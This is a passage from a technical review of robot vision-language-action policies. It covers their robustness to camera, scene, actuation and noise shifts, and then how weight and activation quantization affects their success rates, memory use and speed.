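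The camera view can also mislead a policy. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on one group of LIBERO tasks seen only from the left and another group seen only from the right, then swapped the views. The policy never completed the instructed task, and in about 73% of attempts it performed a task from the group it had seen from that side in training.

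In that experiment the policy followed the image rather than the instruction, while in LIBERO-Goal the instruction determined the movement. The simplest explanation is that a policy relies on whichever cue was enough to predict the action during training. If so, whether a VLA ignores language depends on how it was trained, and the remedy is to train it on data where no single cue is enough to predict the action.

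### Demonstrations that require a different movement

Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different movements. They mirrored or shifted LIBERO scenes, transformed the recorded arm path to match, replayed it in the simulator and kept the successful runs. Their training method also processes each demonstration together with its altered counterpart.

The researchers compared the retrained policy with a π0.5 they trained on the original demonstrations for the same number of steps. Success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped positions and from 21% to 28% with changed tasks. They built the training scenes without using the LIBERO-PRO tests, but both the scenes and the tests involve moved objects, so the swapped positions are less of a distribution shift for the retrained policy.

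Retraining helped with new destinations but not with new objects. When an instruction in the Spatial suite named a new destination, the retrained robot wrongly put the bowl in the original place in 3 of 30 attempts, compared with 29 of 30 before retraining. When the instruction named a new object, both versions still picked up the bowl. The extra demonstrations varied the destination's location, but every Spatial instruction was still about moving a bowl.

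In an early version, mirroring the LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back reduced success on the standard tasks from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes needed different movements but looked much like the originals on camera, so the policy could not determine which movement to make. Left-right mirrors and added shifts, which changed the image more clearly, solved the problem.

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, varied the scenes much more. They generated about 132,600 successful training runs from LIBERO's demonstrations by placing objects and fixtures at random, moving tasks to other rooms and tables, and paraphrasing the instructions. They also used a separate perception network to list the objects and their positions, and the action network uses this list alongside the images. The whole system has 0.21 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as π0.5.

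RageVLA averaged 72% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53% for π0.5 on the public leaderboard, though the fault in the benchmark's instructions may affect that comparison. When π0.5 was given the correct instructions, RageVLA still succeeded more often on changed tasks (52% vs. 26%) and swapped positions (59% vs. 27%). It succeeded less often when objects changed appearance (72% vs. 87%). Singh and Kanjilal had not varied the objects' colors or textures in training.

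To test whether RageVLA used its object list, the researchers shuffled the positions in the list and left the images correct. Success on the standard LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. With correct positions and the target moved 28 centimeters from its usual place, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts when the move was along one table axis and 49.5% when it was along the other, compared with 10.5% and 7% for π0.5.

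Singh and Kanjilal did not test the new data and the object list separately, so either might account for most of the gain. All the results come from simulation. The simulator supplied exact positions for training the perception network, so a physical robot would need another source of position labels. The network also recognizes only LIBERO's objects.

### Penalizing reliance on irrelevant cues

Another approach is to make irrelevant details harder for the policy to use. Kim and colleagues' method, Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL), starts by training two video encoders on clips altered with new viewpoints, backgrounds, camera settings and image defects. One encoder learns to produce similar outputs for the same clip under different alterations, so it should capture the task. The other learns to produce similar outputs for different clips under the same alteration, so it should capture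 the visual conditions. An extra loss term discourages overlap between the two.

The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next moments of the demonstration. A penalty also keeps the policy's representation of the current moment from carrying the information in the other encoder's output. The robot needs neither encoder at run time.

In the test with swapped camera views, DILL completed the requested task in 58% of attempts and instead performed a task associated with the camera view in 5%. A version that predicted ordinary video features, without separating the task from visual conditions, never completed the requested task, so predicting the future was not enough by itself.

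Kim and colleagues also separated the effect of DILL from that of the altered clips by training a control policy on the same augmented data with ordinary imitation. Both policies succeeded in about 82% of standard LIBERO attempts, but DILL averaged 69.1% and the control 38.2% under the camera, light, background and noise perturbations of LIBERO-Plus. Neither policy had trained on LIBERO-Plus images, though the altered clips covered the same general kinds of change.

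The method has drawbacks. When OpenVLA-OFT was restricted to the external camera, as DILL was, it succeeded in 95.3% of standard attempts. Its average fell to 57.7% under the four perturbations, but it did better than DILL with new lighting or backgrounds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing visual cues may also remove information that helps under normal conditions.

DILL also improved success rates on a physical robot. Under the kinds of perturbation that the encoders had trained on, success rose from 48.3% with an ordinary VLA to 83.8% with DILL. Under kinds they had not trained on, which were cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter in front of the camera, it rose from 64.0% to 82.0%. The second result is better evidence that DILL protects against unexpected changes.

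### Correcting the view from a new camera

Moving a robot's camera may require only a small correction to the policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* that moving the camera mainly distorts the vision encoder's output. On their account, the later parts of the network can still control the arm but receive features they can't use.

They tested this on π0.5 by freezing the whole network and training one adjustment to the visual tokens *F*:

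*F*′ = (1 + *γ*) ⊙ *F* + *β*.

The vectors *γ* and *β* scale and shift each of the 2,048 features, and ⊙ denotes feature-by-feature multiplication. The two vectors add only about 4,000 parameters. With one demonstration per task from the new view, average success across new camera positions in simulation rose from 48.5% to 87.1%.

A larger correction inside the vision encoder reached 90.8% with 4.7 million parameters. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Applying LoRA throughout the policy reached 90.3% with 467 million parameters.

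The large recovery from 4,000 numbers is good evidence that the policy retained the skills it needed. It is weaker evidence that the fault lies in the encoder, because a correction in one part of a network can compensate for a problem in another. The supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* offers a proof that such corrections restore the original behavior. But the proof compares the corrected features with a single average of the training features, so a policy could satisfy it by acting the same way in every scene.

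These corrections also require a demonstration from the new view, so they suit a planned camera change better than an unexpected bump. Li and colleagues adapted π0.5 on a physical Franka arm with a single demonstration and report consistent success on five tasks, but give no success rates.

### Changes that no image shows

A retuned motor controller or a heavier gripper changes how a robot responds to commands without changing the first camera image. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) call such changes actuation shifts in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*. Later images show the arm in an unexpected place, but a policy that receives only the current observation has no record of its past commands to compare them with.

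Changes in a robot's dynamics can sharply reduce a policy's success. In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested Cosmos-Policy, which predicts future video frames together with actions. Tripling the stiffness of the arm's controller reduced success on LIBERO-Spatial from 98% to 15%, and a constant downward force of 30 newtons, about the weight of 3 kilograms, reduced it to 9%. Delays of one and two steps did little harm, leaving success at 98% and 92%. Training with randomly varied dynamics did not solve the problem, as the retrained policy did even worse than the original under changes absent from that training.

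Their remedy, Probe, Estimate, Act (PEA), moves the arm briefly before each task to find out how it responds. It describes the motion along each of six axes as

Δ*x*<sub>t</sub> ≈ *k* · *g* · *a*<sub>t−δ</sub> + *β*.

Here *a* is the command and *k* is the normal motion per unit of command. The gain *g* measures how strongly the arm responds compared with normal, *δ* is the delay in steps, and *β* is the drift from an outside force. On an unchanged arm, *g* is 1, and *δ* and *β* are zero.

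The test movement takes 30 steps. The robot rests for two steps, pushes along one axis for two steps and back for two, then does the same for the other axes, and finally closes and opens the gripper. The pushes cancel out, so any net movement along an axis should equal 30*β*. The size of the response gives the gain, and its lag gives the delay.

PEA then replaces each command *a* with *a*/*g* − *β*/(*kg*). Under the formula, this restores the normal motion, *k* times the original command. Changing the commands' values cannot undo a delay, so PEA pauses the arm after each chunk until the last commands have taken effect. The policy's next observation then shows the finished movement.

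PEA cannot correct for a moved camera by measuring motion. To handle camera changes, Liu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on successful runs with different cameras and motor gains. The table gives success rates for Cosmos-Policy on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Change | Original policy | PEA without adapter | PEA with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor gains, gripper force and camera, within the training ranges | 42.8% | 76.3% | 93.0% |
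| The same kinds of change plus a new one, such as a camera farther away | 40.8% | 68.8% | 87.8% |
| Stiffness, load or delay, none of them varied in training | 61.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% |

The rise from 42.8% to 93.0% therefore combines the effects of two remedies, and it was measured under changes like those the adapter was trained on. The last row is a better test of the probe. PEA generalizes to these changes because it fits an explicit formula instead of relying on a network trained on examples. The probe also helped OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate under changes in stiffness, load and delay rose from 63.5% to 89.0%.

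Correcting commands with a wrong estimate can do more harm than leaving them uncorrected. Liu and colleagues tried a simpler version that measured only the gain, and it never succeeded when commands were delayed. The delayed response to a forward push coincided with the backward push, so the estimated gain could become negative and the program could reverse the commands. With a softer controller on LIBERO-Goal, even the complete method reduced success from 79% to 62% without the adapter and to 55% with it.

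PEA also assumes that the arm's dynamics stay the same throughout the task. The robot makes its test movement with an empty gripper, so it can't measure the weight of a pan it lifts later. On a physical AgileX PiPER arm carrying an extra 200 grams, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts without PEA and 8 of 10 with it. A difference this large could easily be due to chance with so few attempts.

### Training against noise

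A short test movement can measure a constant change, but it can't predict random noise during the task. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained policies to tolerate disturbances. Their 17 simulated perturbations affect actions, images, surroundings or instructions.

Small errors in the actions lowered success rates the most. The success rate of π0 fell to 52.4% when the action noise was 2.5% of the allowed range, and to zero when it was 5%. BYOVLA, an earlier method that edits distracting regions out of the camera image, improved success under image perturbations by 4.0 points on average but did not help with other kinds of perturbation.

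RobustVLA adds to π0's training in two ways. It searches for the small change to each demonstrated action chunk that most increases the training loss, then trains the policy on both the original and changed actions. It also alters the images or instruction and requires the policy to produce the same actions as before.

At each training step, the program chooses the input perturbation *i* with the highest score

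*r*<sub>i</sub> + *α*√(log *n* / *n*<sub>i</sub>),

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the increase in loss that the perturbation causes, *n* is the number of steps so far and *n*<sub>i</sub> is how often the program has chosen it. Training thus concentrates on the most harmful perturbations and occasionally returns to rarely used ones. The constant *α* sets the balance.

Average success over the 17 perturbations was 62.6% for π0, 64.0% with BYOVLA and 76.6% with RobustVLA. RobustVLA barely changed success on undisturbed tasks, which was 95.5% compared with 96.0% for π0. Its gains varied widely across perturbations. With dead pixels in the image, success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%, which accounts for about 4 of the 14 points of average gain. With Gaussian action noise, success rose only from 31.4% to 36.0%.

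RobustVLA draws its training perturbations from the set used in the test, so these results show protection against disturbances that developers anticipated. The method also assumes that a disturbance leaves the correct action unchanged. This is reasonable for a dead pixel or a paraphrase, but false when two objects swap positions, so RobustVLA doesn't address the problem of policies retrieving familiar movements.

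Guo and colleagues also trained policies for a physical Fairino FR5 arm, with 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Under disturbances, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. In the conference version of the paper, they also report that RobustVLA's lead over π0 shrank to 30 points when demonstrations were abundant. Robust training evidently helps in part by compensating for scarce data.

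### Is more data enough?

More demonstrations of the same kind do not close the gap. Chen and colleagues trained policies on 25% to 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations, keeping the number of training steps fixed. Even with all the demonstrations, success in every suite was at least 34 points lower with swapped positions or changed tasks than on the standard tasks.

Varying the demonstrations can help even when their number stays the same. On the physical UR5e, spreading 400 demonstrations over four layouts instead of one raised successes from 3 to 30 out of 40. Processing matching demonstrations together raised them to 35.

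That last step suggests that ordinary training can leave useful variety in the data unused. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the recordings already include the same instructions in different scenes. Training π0.5 on matched pairs of these recordings raised the share of five-task sequences it completed from 58% to 76% without new demonstrations, though Chen and colleagues trained each version only once.

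Training on varied data also has limited benefits. The additional training data in LIBERO-Plus greatly improved performance with moved cameras but helped little with new starting poses. Even for cameras, Li and colleagues found that the retrained OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88.1% of attempts after small viewpoint changes but only 42.1% after large ones.

The effect of larger pretraining datasets is less clear. Guo and colleagues found that π0 outperformed OpenVLA by 27.9 points under their perturbations, which they attribute partly to π0's larger and more diverse training data. But the two models also have different backbones and produce actions differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data.

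Despite broad pretraining, π0.5 also failed in 73% of attempts with swapped objects after its developers adapted it to LIBERO. RageVLA, whose action network had no pretraining on other robot data, did much better on that test. When objects have been moved, the variety of the demonstrations used to adapt a policy, and perhaps the form in which it receives object positions, may matter more than the size of the model or its pretraining dataset.

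## How does low precision alter a policy's actions?

A quantized policy computes with coarser numbers, so its action chunk differs from the one it would produce at full precision, even when the room looks exactly as it did in training. With 8-bit weights, the difference is nearly always harmless in simulation. With 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, the simplest rounding method can reduce a nearly perfect policy's success rate to zero. Between these extremes, the effect depends largely on which layers developers round and how they choose the rounding grid.

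### Rounding and outliers

A signed 4-bit number can take 16 values, the integers from −8 to 7. To store a group of weights, a quantizer picks a step size *s* and replaces each weight *w* with the nearest whole number of steps:

*ŵ* = *s* · round(*w* / *s*).

A common choice for *s* is the largest magnitude in the group divided by 7. For the weights 0.12, −0.40, 0.03 and 0.70, this gives a step of 0.1. The weights then round to 0.1, −0.4, 0 and 0.7, and none moves by more than half a step.

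If the group also contains an outlier of 2.8, the step grows to 0.4, and the original four weights become 0, −0.4, 0 and 0.8. The weight 0.03 had already rounded to 0 at the smaller step, and now 0.12 does too. Each bit removed roughly doubles the step. At 8 bits, the largest integer is 127, so the step would be only 0.022 even with the outlier, and neither small weight would round to 0.

Quantizers limit the damage by dividing the weights into small groups, each with its own step size. *VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation on π0.5 with 3-bit weights. The policy never succeeded on LIBERO-Spatial with one step size per row of a weight matrix, but it succeeded in 97.5% of attempts with one for every 64 weights. With 4-bit weights, it succeeded in 97% to 98% of attempts under every grouping tested.

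Activations are harder to round than weights. Weights are fixed, so a quantizer can fit a step to each small group in advance. Activations change with every image, and all the values in a token often share one step. A few channels (positions in the token's vector) tend to carry much larger values than the rest, and one such channel sets the step for the whole token, as the 2.8 did for the other weights.

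### Four general methods

Robotics researchers took their first quantization methods from work on language models. Round-to-nearest (RTN) simply applies the formula above to every number. It needs no sample inputs, because it can compute an activation's step from the largest value in the current token. But it treats all rounding errors as equally important, even though an error in a weight that multiplies large activations changes the output more.

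AWQ uses sample inputs to find the weights that multiply large activations. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the matching activations down by the same factor, so the exact product stays the same but the rounding error shrinks. In the example, the weight 0.03 rounded to 0. Multiplying it by 4 gives 0.12, which rounds to 0.1. Because the activation is divided by 4, the effective weight is 0.025.

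GPTQ is designed to preserve each layer's output on the sample inputs. It rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining weights to offset the error. Suppose two weights of 0.04 always multiply equal activations. With a step of 0.1, RTN rounds both to 0. GPTQ rounds the first to 0, adds its 0.04 to the second, and rounds that 0.08 to 0.1. The two weights then sum to 0.1, which is much closer to the original 0.08 than RTN's sum of 0.

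AWQ and GPTQ round only weights, while SmoothQuant is designed for rounding activations as well. It divides each activation channel by a factor *d* and multiplies the matching weights by *d*. In the version that Xu, Jin and colleagues tested, the factor for channel *j* is

*d*<sub>j</sub> = *a*<sub>j</sub><sup>α</sup> / *w*<sub>j</sub><sup>1−α</sup>,

where *a*<sub>j</sub> is the channel's largest activation and *w*<sub>j</sub> the largest matching weight. With *α* = 0.5, peaks of 40 and 0.4 give a factor of 10, so both peaks become 4. A larger *α* usually shifts more of the difficulty from the activations to the weights.

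A quantization method with lower action error doesn't necessarily make a robot succeed more often. On one recorded run of OpenVLA-OFT with its language model at 4 bits, AWQ's average action error was 31% lower than RTN's. But the robot succeeded in 98% of attempts with RTN and 99% with AWQ, so the task was too easy to show whether the lower error mattered.

### Methods designed for robot policies

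General methods try to preserve a network's intermediate numbers. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *QVLA*, argue that a quantizer for robots should preserve the actions instead. QVLA considers each channel separately, here meaning one row of a weight matrix, and scores it by the action error that rounding it causes:

*s* = E[‖*ã* − *a*‖²].

Here *a* is the full-precision action and *ã* is the action after rounding only that channel. Measuring every channel would take too long, so QVLA first estimates the scores from how strongly the action responds to each channel and how large the rounding error is. It then measures the most important channels exactly. All channels start at 16 bits, and QVLA repeatedly lowers the precision of those that add the least action error per bit saved. A channel can end at 8, 4, 2 or 0 bits, where 0 removes it.

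QVLA keeps the action head at 16 bits, as well as the projector that passes visual features to the language model. On LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT averaged a 96.0% success rate with QVLA at W4A4 (4-bit weights and activations), compared with 97.1% at full precision and 73.4% with SmoothQuant.

Ranjan and Savakis (2026), in *Mix-QVLA*, object that a policy can produce nearly the same action even when rounding has disturbed the internal features that supported it. When they rounded OpenVLA's parts separately, rounding the language model caused relatively little action error but disturbed these features the most. Their method assigns bits according to this disturbance. It retained 96.3% success on OpenVLA-OFT, too close to QVLA's result to show which measure is better.

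Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *QuantVLA*, focus on action heads that refine noise over several steps. These heads contain attention layers, which score how relevant tokens are to one another and turn the scores into weights. If rounding increases the spread of the scores, attention concentrates too strongly on a few tokens. If it reduces the spread, attention becomes too even. QuantVLA corrects the scores with the factor

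*α* = std(full-precision scores) / std(quantized scores),

estimated from sample inputs. A similar factor restores the overall size of each attention layer's output.

QuantVLA also leaves the action head's attention layers unrounded, and this produced most of the improvement. At W4A8, π0.5 averaged 76.3% on LIBERO with every linear layer of its language model and action head rounded. Keeping those attention layers unrounded raised the average to 95.4%, and adding the two corrections raised it to 97.6%, about the same as the full-precision policy's 97.1%.

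Akbari, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *ActQuant*, aim for fewer than 4 bits per weight. ActQuant gives each weight matrix in the backbone its own bit width, depending mainly on how closely the matrix's output is statistically related to the demonstrated actions. All weights within a matrix share a format, which suits ordinary hardware better than QVLA's mixture of formats within a matrix. ActQuant then chooses the step *s* for each small block to minimize

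Σ *ω*<sub>i</sub>(*w*<sub>i</sub> − *s* · *q*<sub>i</sub>)²,

where *q*<sub>i</sub> is the stored integer and *ω*<sub>i</sub> is larger for weights that strongly affect the action loss.

The choice of quantization step mattered much more than mixing bit widths. At about 2.6 bits per weight, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 4.5% of attempts with round-to-nearest (RTN) quantization. Choosing steps that favored large weights raised this to 57.7%, and also favoring weights that affect the actions raised it to 89.9%. Mixing bit widths added only 2.2 percentage points.

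At 3 bits, ActQuant reached 95.0%, AWQ 91.5% and QVLA 37.4%. The comparison may be unfair to QVLA, because Akbari and colleagues gave every method 60 sample runs but report that QVLA normally uses 512.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloQ-VLA*, apply W4A4 to both the language model and the whole action head. Their method relies on the fact that rotating a layer's activations *X* and rotating its weights *W* to match leaves the product unchanged:

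*XW* = (*XR*)(*R*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*).

A suitable rotation *R* spreads an outlier across many channels. For example, it can turn the activations (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value and therefore the rounding step.

Weights and activations usually need different rotations, so HoloQ-VLA combines a rotation fitted to the weights with the Hadamard transform, a fixed mixing operation that spreads out activation outliers. On GR00T N1.5, the weight rotation alone lowered LIBERO success from 83.0% to 79.3%, while the combination raised it to 87.8%. The method also stores separate step sizes for activations at each stage of noise refinement, because some activations shrink by 15% to 20% over those stages.

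On GR00T N1.5, HoloQ-VLA scored 87.8%, compared with 86.5% at full precision. On π0.5, it scored 98.0%, compared with 97.1%. Each quantized result used only 100 attempts per suite, so these small apparent gains could easily be due to chance, but the results do show that W4A4 quantization need not ruin a policy's performance.

### Changing only the precision

Most of these studies change the method, the layers and the number of bits together, so it is hard to tell what caused a drop in performance. VLAQuantBench uses RTN throughout and varies the precision and the choice of layers. It covers 409 runs with 94,574 simulated attempts. All four policies ran on LIBERO, and X-VLA also ran on three other benchmarks. The software rounds each number and then computes at normal precision, so the results show the effect on success but not on speed.

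The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites, with 190 or 200 attempts per suite in each setting.

| Precision | π0.5 | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 97% | 75% | 97% | 98% |
| W8 | 98% | 74% | 97% | 97% |
| W4 | 97% | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| W3 | 97% | 63% | 58% | 96% |
| W8A8 | 97% | 72% | 29% | 97% |
| W4A8 | 98% | 68% | 26% | 97% |
| W4A4 | 0% | 56% | 0% | 0% |

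With 8-bit weights, every policy stayed within 2 points of its full-precision score on every suite. With 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4), three of the four policies scored zero on all suites. W4A4 similarly lowered X-VLA's success on SIMPLER, a benchmark that simulates Google's robot, from 67.6% to 3.9%, while 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations (W4A8) left it at 67.7%.

Some failures on particular task suites are also not visible in the averages. With 3-bit weights, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in at least 71.5% of attempts on each of three suites but only 8.0% on the long tasks.

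Xu, Jin and colleagues next applied W4A4 to one part of each policy at a time. The table gives success on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Policy | Only vision encoder rounded | Only language model rounded | Only action head rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 37.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% |
| π0 | 76.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 67.9% | 96.3% | 0.0% |

The part that most needs protection differs among the four policies. Xu, Yang and colleagues had found the vision encoder robust and the projector and action head most fragile in their tests. But with RTN at W4A4, the language model was the most fragile part of π0.5 and the least fragile part of X-VLA.

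Raising activation precision from 4 to 6 bits removed most of the failures. With 4-bit weights, rounding only π0.5's language model resulted in zero success at 4 and 5 activation bits, but 97.5% at 6. For X-VLA's action head, success was zero at 4 bits, 36.8% at 5 and 91.1% at 6. OpenVLA-OFT's action head was the exception, with only 20.5% success even at 8 bits, but 97.0% when its activations were not rounded.

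### Rounding more layers can help

Rounding more layers in π0.5's action head sometimes improved the policy. The next table shows LIBERO-Spatial success when different groups of layers ran at W4A4. The normalization layers rescale signals inside the network, and the down, gate and up projections belong to blocks that process each token separately.

| Rounded layers | Number | RTN | With quantizer calibration |
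|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.0% | – |
| Attention | 72 | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Normalization | 36 | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| Attention and normalization | 108 | 1.5% | 97.5% |
| Those 108 and the down projections | 126 | 7.0% | 99.0% |
| Those 126 and the gate and up projections | 162 | 26.5% | Not tested |
| Those 126 and five other layers | 131 | 78.5% | Not tested |
| Whole action head | 167 | 70.5% | 98.5% |

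Rounding only the attention layers or only the normalization layers lowered the success rate by at most 5.5 points, but rounding both lowered it by 97.5 points. Extending the rounding from 126 layers to all 167 raised success from 7.0% to 70.5%, a gain of 63.5 points (95% interval 46.0 to 80.5, allowing for differences between tasks). In three repeats on LIBERO-Object, the same change raised success from at most 2% to at least 60%.

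A success rate can exaggerate small differences, since a slightly worse grasp may turn a success into a failure. To rule this out, Xu, Jin and colleagues recorded 20 full-precision runs and gave each rounded policy the same images and starting noise. For the median action chunk, the combined error from the attention and normalization layers was 2.9 times the sum of the sizes of their separate errors. It could not have exceeded that sum if the errors had simply added up.

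The recovery appeared in the same test. Rounding all 167 layers instead of 126 reduced the error in 217 of 219 action chunks and lowered the average error from 0.514 to 0.390. The additional rounding therefore improved the predicted actions themselves, before any feedback from the simulator.

The errors from the added layers may partly cancel those from the other 126. The gripper command was off by −0.057 on average with 126 rounded layers and by only −0.004 with all 167, but this doesn't prove that cancellation caused the recovery. Adding just five of the layers to the 126 gave 78.5% success, so most of the recovery can come from those five.

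The effect disappears at higher activation precision. With W4 or W4A8, the policy succeeded in at least 97.5% of attempts whichever group of layers in the same comparison was quantized. Calibrating the quantizer also removes the effect, as the last column of the table shows. The calibration used two full-precision runs to apply SmoothQuant-style scaling and cap extreme activations. The effect is therefore a property of RTN at W4A4 and is probably weak evidence about 4-bit policies in general.

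### The layer that broke OpenVLA-OFT

OpenVLA-OFT's failures had a much simpler cause, which was quantizing the last layer of its action head. This layer has 28,672 weights, or 4,096 for each of the seven numbers in an action. On LIBERO-Spatial, applying W4A8 to this layer alone lowered success from 100% to 18.0%. Applying it to the head's largest layer, which has 117 million weights, lowered success only to 99.0%.

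Leaving the last layer unrounded rescued the policy. The other 441 of the 442 layers in the test stayed at low precision.

| Suite and precision | All layers rounded | Last layer protected |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, W4A8 | 21.5% | 97.5% |
| Object, W4A8 | 2.5% | 97.0% |
| Goal, W4A8 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Long, W4A8 | 76.0% | 94.0% |
| Long, W3 | 8.0% | 93.5% |

Protection worked equally well at W8A8. Smaller weight groups were a poor substitute, since using groups of 32 instead of 128 in the action head at W3 raised the success rate on the long tasks only from 9.5% to 17.5%.

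The last layer directly produces the robot's action, so no later layer can dampen its errors. That may explain why it is sensitive to rounding, but not every final layer is. The corresponding layer in π0.5 is similar in size, and rounding it alone to W4A4 left success at 97.0%. π0.5's repeated noise refinement can't explain the difference, because success was still 98.0% when the policy used the rounded layer with a single refinement step.

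Activation outliers did not identify the vulnerable layer either. Kurtosis, a measure of how extreme a distribution's outliers are, was 834 for the inputs to OpenVLA-OFT's last layer and 835 for the inputs to a neighboring pair of layers. Yet the policy succeeded 99.5% of the time with the pair rounded to W4A8 and only 18.0% with the last layer rounded. Developers have to round a layer and run the policy to find out whether it is vulnerable.

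### Quantizer calibration and conflicting results

Quantizer calibration can also make a policy worse. The two-run recipe that repaired π0.5's action head lowered π0's success at W4A4 from 61.0% to 10.5% when applied to the whole policy. On the whole of OpenVLA-OFT, success was between zero and 9.5%. Even π0.5, with the whole policy at W4A4, had zero success at *α* = 0.5, compared with 91.5% at *α* = 0.75. Three other pairs of sample runs gave 88.0% to 90.5%, so the high success rate did not depend on one particular pair.

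Published results for π0.5 with 4-bit weights also disagree sharply. Wang and colleagues report success rates of 16.0% with GPTQ and 11.5% with AWQ after quantizing the language model and action head. VLAQuantBench reports 94% to 99% success on each suite, even though it used a simpler method, round-to-nearest (RTN), and also quantized the vision encoder.

The gap is more likely due to how Wang and colleagues set up GPTQ and AWQ for the action head than to the number of bits. In the same experiments, SmoothQuant also rounded the weights to 4 bits, along with the activations to 8, and still reached 96.8%. When Akbari and colleagues applied GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits to only π0.5's backbone, success was about 96%.

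Results for DuQuant, an older method that also uses rotations, show a similar discrepancy. With π0.5's language model and action head at W4A8, Zhang and colleagues measured 76.3% success, while Wang and colleagues measured 95.0%. A method's name and bit width are evidently not enough to predict a policy's performance.

### Results on physical robots

Several teams tested their quantized policies on real arms. The QVLA team rounded π0's weights to 8 bits for a two-armed robot, and the 8-bit and full-precision versions each succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts. Akbari and colleagues ran π0.5 with a 3-bit backbone on a UR3 arm, where it succeeded in 60 of 80 attempts, compared with 62 at full precision. On harder tasks, most of them using two arms, their method succeeded in 32 of 60 attempts, AWQ in 25 and the full-precision policy in 35.

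On another two-armed robot, Wang and colleagues awarded points for each completed stage of five tasks, with 10 attempts per task. HoloQ-VLA at W4A4 averaged 51.0 out of 100, compared with 49.6 for full-precision π0.5. QuantVLA averaged 25.0. It moved the arms jerkily, and its predicted actions sometimes contained spikes.

VLAQuantBench has the largest physical test, with 1,200 attempts. Xu, Jin and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 200 demonstrations each for a Franka Research 3 arm, then quantized both models with RTN. Each figure in the table comes from 50 attempts.

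| Task | Policy | W4A8 | W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | OpenVLA-OFT | 14% | 86% |
| Pick | π0.5 | 22% | 80% |
| Pick and place | OpenVLA-OFT | 16% | 70% |
| Pick and place | π0.5 | 32% | 82% |

W8 and W8A8 stayed within 6 points of full precision, while W3 substantially reduced success in all four cases. W4A8 scored 18 to 40 points below W4. These figures imply that 4-bit weights alone also reduced success in every case.

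Results in the LIBERO simulator would have been a poor guide to those on the Franka arm. On LIBERO, π0.5 did as well at W4A8 as at full precision, but on the arm it usually failed. OpenVLA-OFT usually failed at W8A8 on LIBERO but did well on the arm. Because the physical policies had different training and tasks, the contrast suggests that a precision that is safe for one trained version of a policy may be unsafe for another, but it doesn't show that the simulator was wrong. The researchers did not test on the arm whether protecting OpenVLA-OFT's last layer, or calibrating the quantizer for π0.5's action head, would prevent the failures at W4A8.

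## Does low precision save memory and time on a robot?

Low precision reliably saves memory, but it often saves no time. In tests on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a robot computer, some 4-bit policies ran nearly twice as slowly as their 16-bit versions, and others ran nearly twice as fast. The result depends on which layers the researchers quantized, how the software handles the smaller numbers, and what baseline they used.

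### Memory-bound and compute-bound layers

To run a layer, a GPU (graphics chip) fetches the layer's weights from memory and multiplies them by the activations. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace. A layer with *F* arithmetic operations and *W* bytes of weights takes at least

max(*F* / *P*, *W* / *B*),

where *P* is the GPU's peak number of operations per second and *B* is the number of bytes it can fetch per second. The layer is compute-bound if the first term is larger and memory-bound if the second is. The boundary, called the ridge, lies where *F*/*W* equals *P*/*B*. For the H100, a data-center GPU, that is about 214 operations per byte.

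Quantizing only the weights shrinks *W* and leaves *F* unchanged, so it can speed up only memory-bound layers. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so *F*/*W* is roughly the number of tokens the layer processes at once. A chatbot generates one token at a time, so its layers are strongly memory-bound, and 4-bit weights can make them up to four times as fast.

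Compute, rather than memory bandwidth, limits the speed of most of a VLA's backbone. π0.5 processes its 968 image and text tokens in a single pass, and Bukhari and colleagues measured a median of 498 operations per byte in its language model, well above the ridge. The action expert handles only 10 tokens at a time and performs about 10 operations per byte. Quantizers that compress only the backbone therefore shrink the weights where doing so saves the least time.

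### Where π0.5 spends its time

Bukhari and colleagues profiled one call to the unquantized π0.5 on an H100, using its developers' PyTorch software without compiling it.

| Part of the call | Time |
|---|---|
| Work outside the GPU, including launching its operations | 71.1 ms |
| Action expert: multiplications by weights | 10.5 ms |
| Action expert: attention, normalization and other steps | 27.0 ms |
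| Backbone layers that methods usually quantize | 11.0 ms |
| All other GPU work | 10.9 ms |
| Total | 130.5 ms |

Quantizing the usual layers could make the call at most 1.09 times as fast, because the call would still last 119.5 ms if those layers took no time. The action expert takes 63% of the GPU time, and every method that Bukhari and colleagues ran on π0.5 leaves it at 16 bits. Quantizing its weights would save at most another 10.5 ms.

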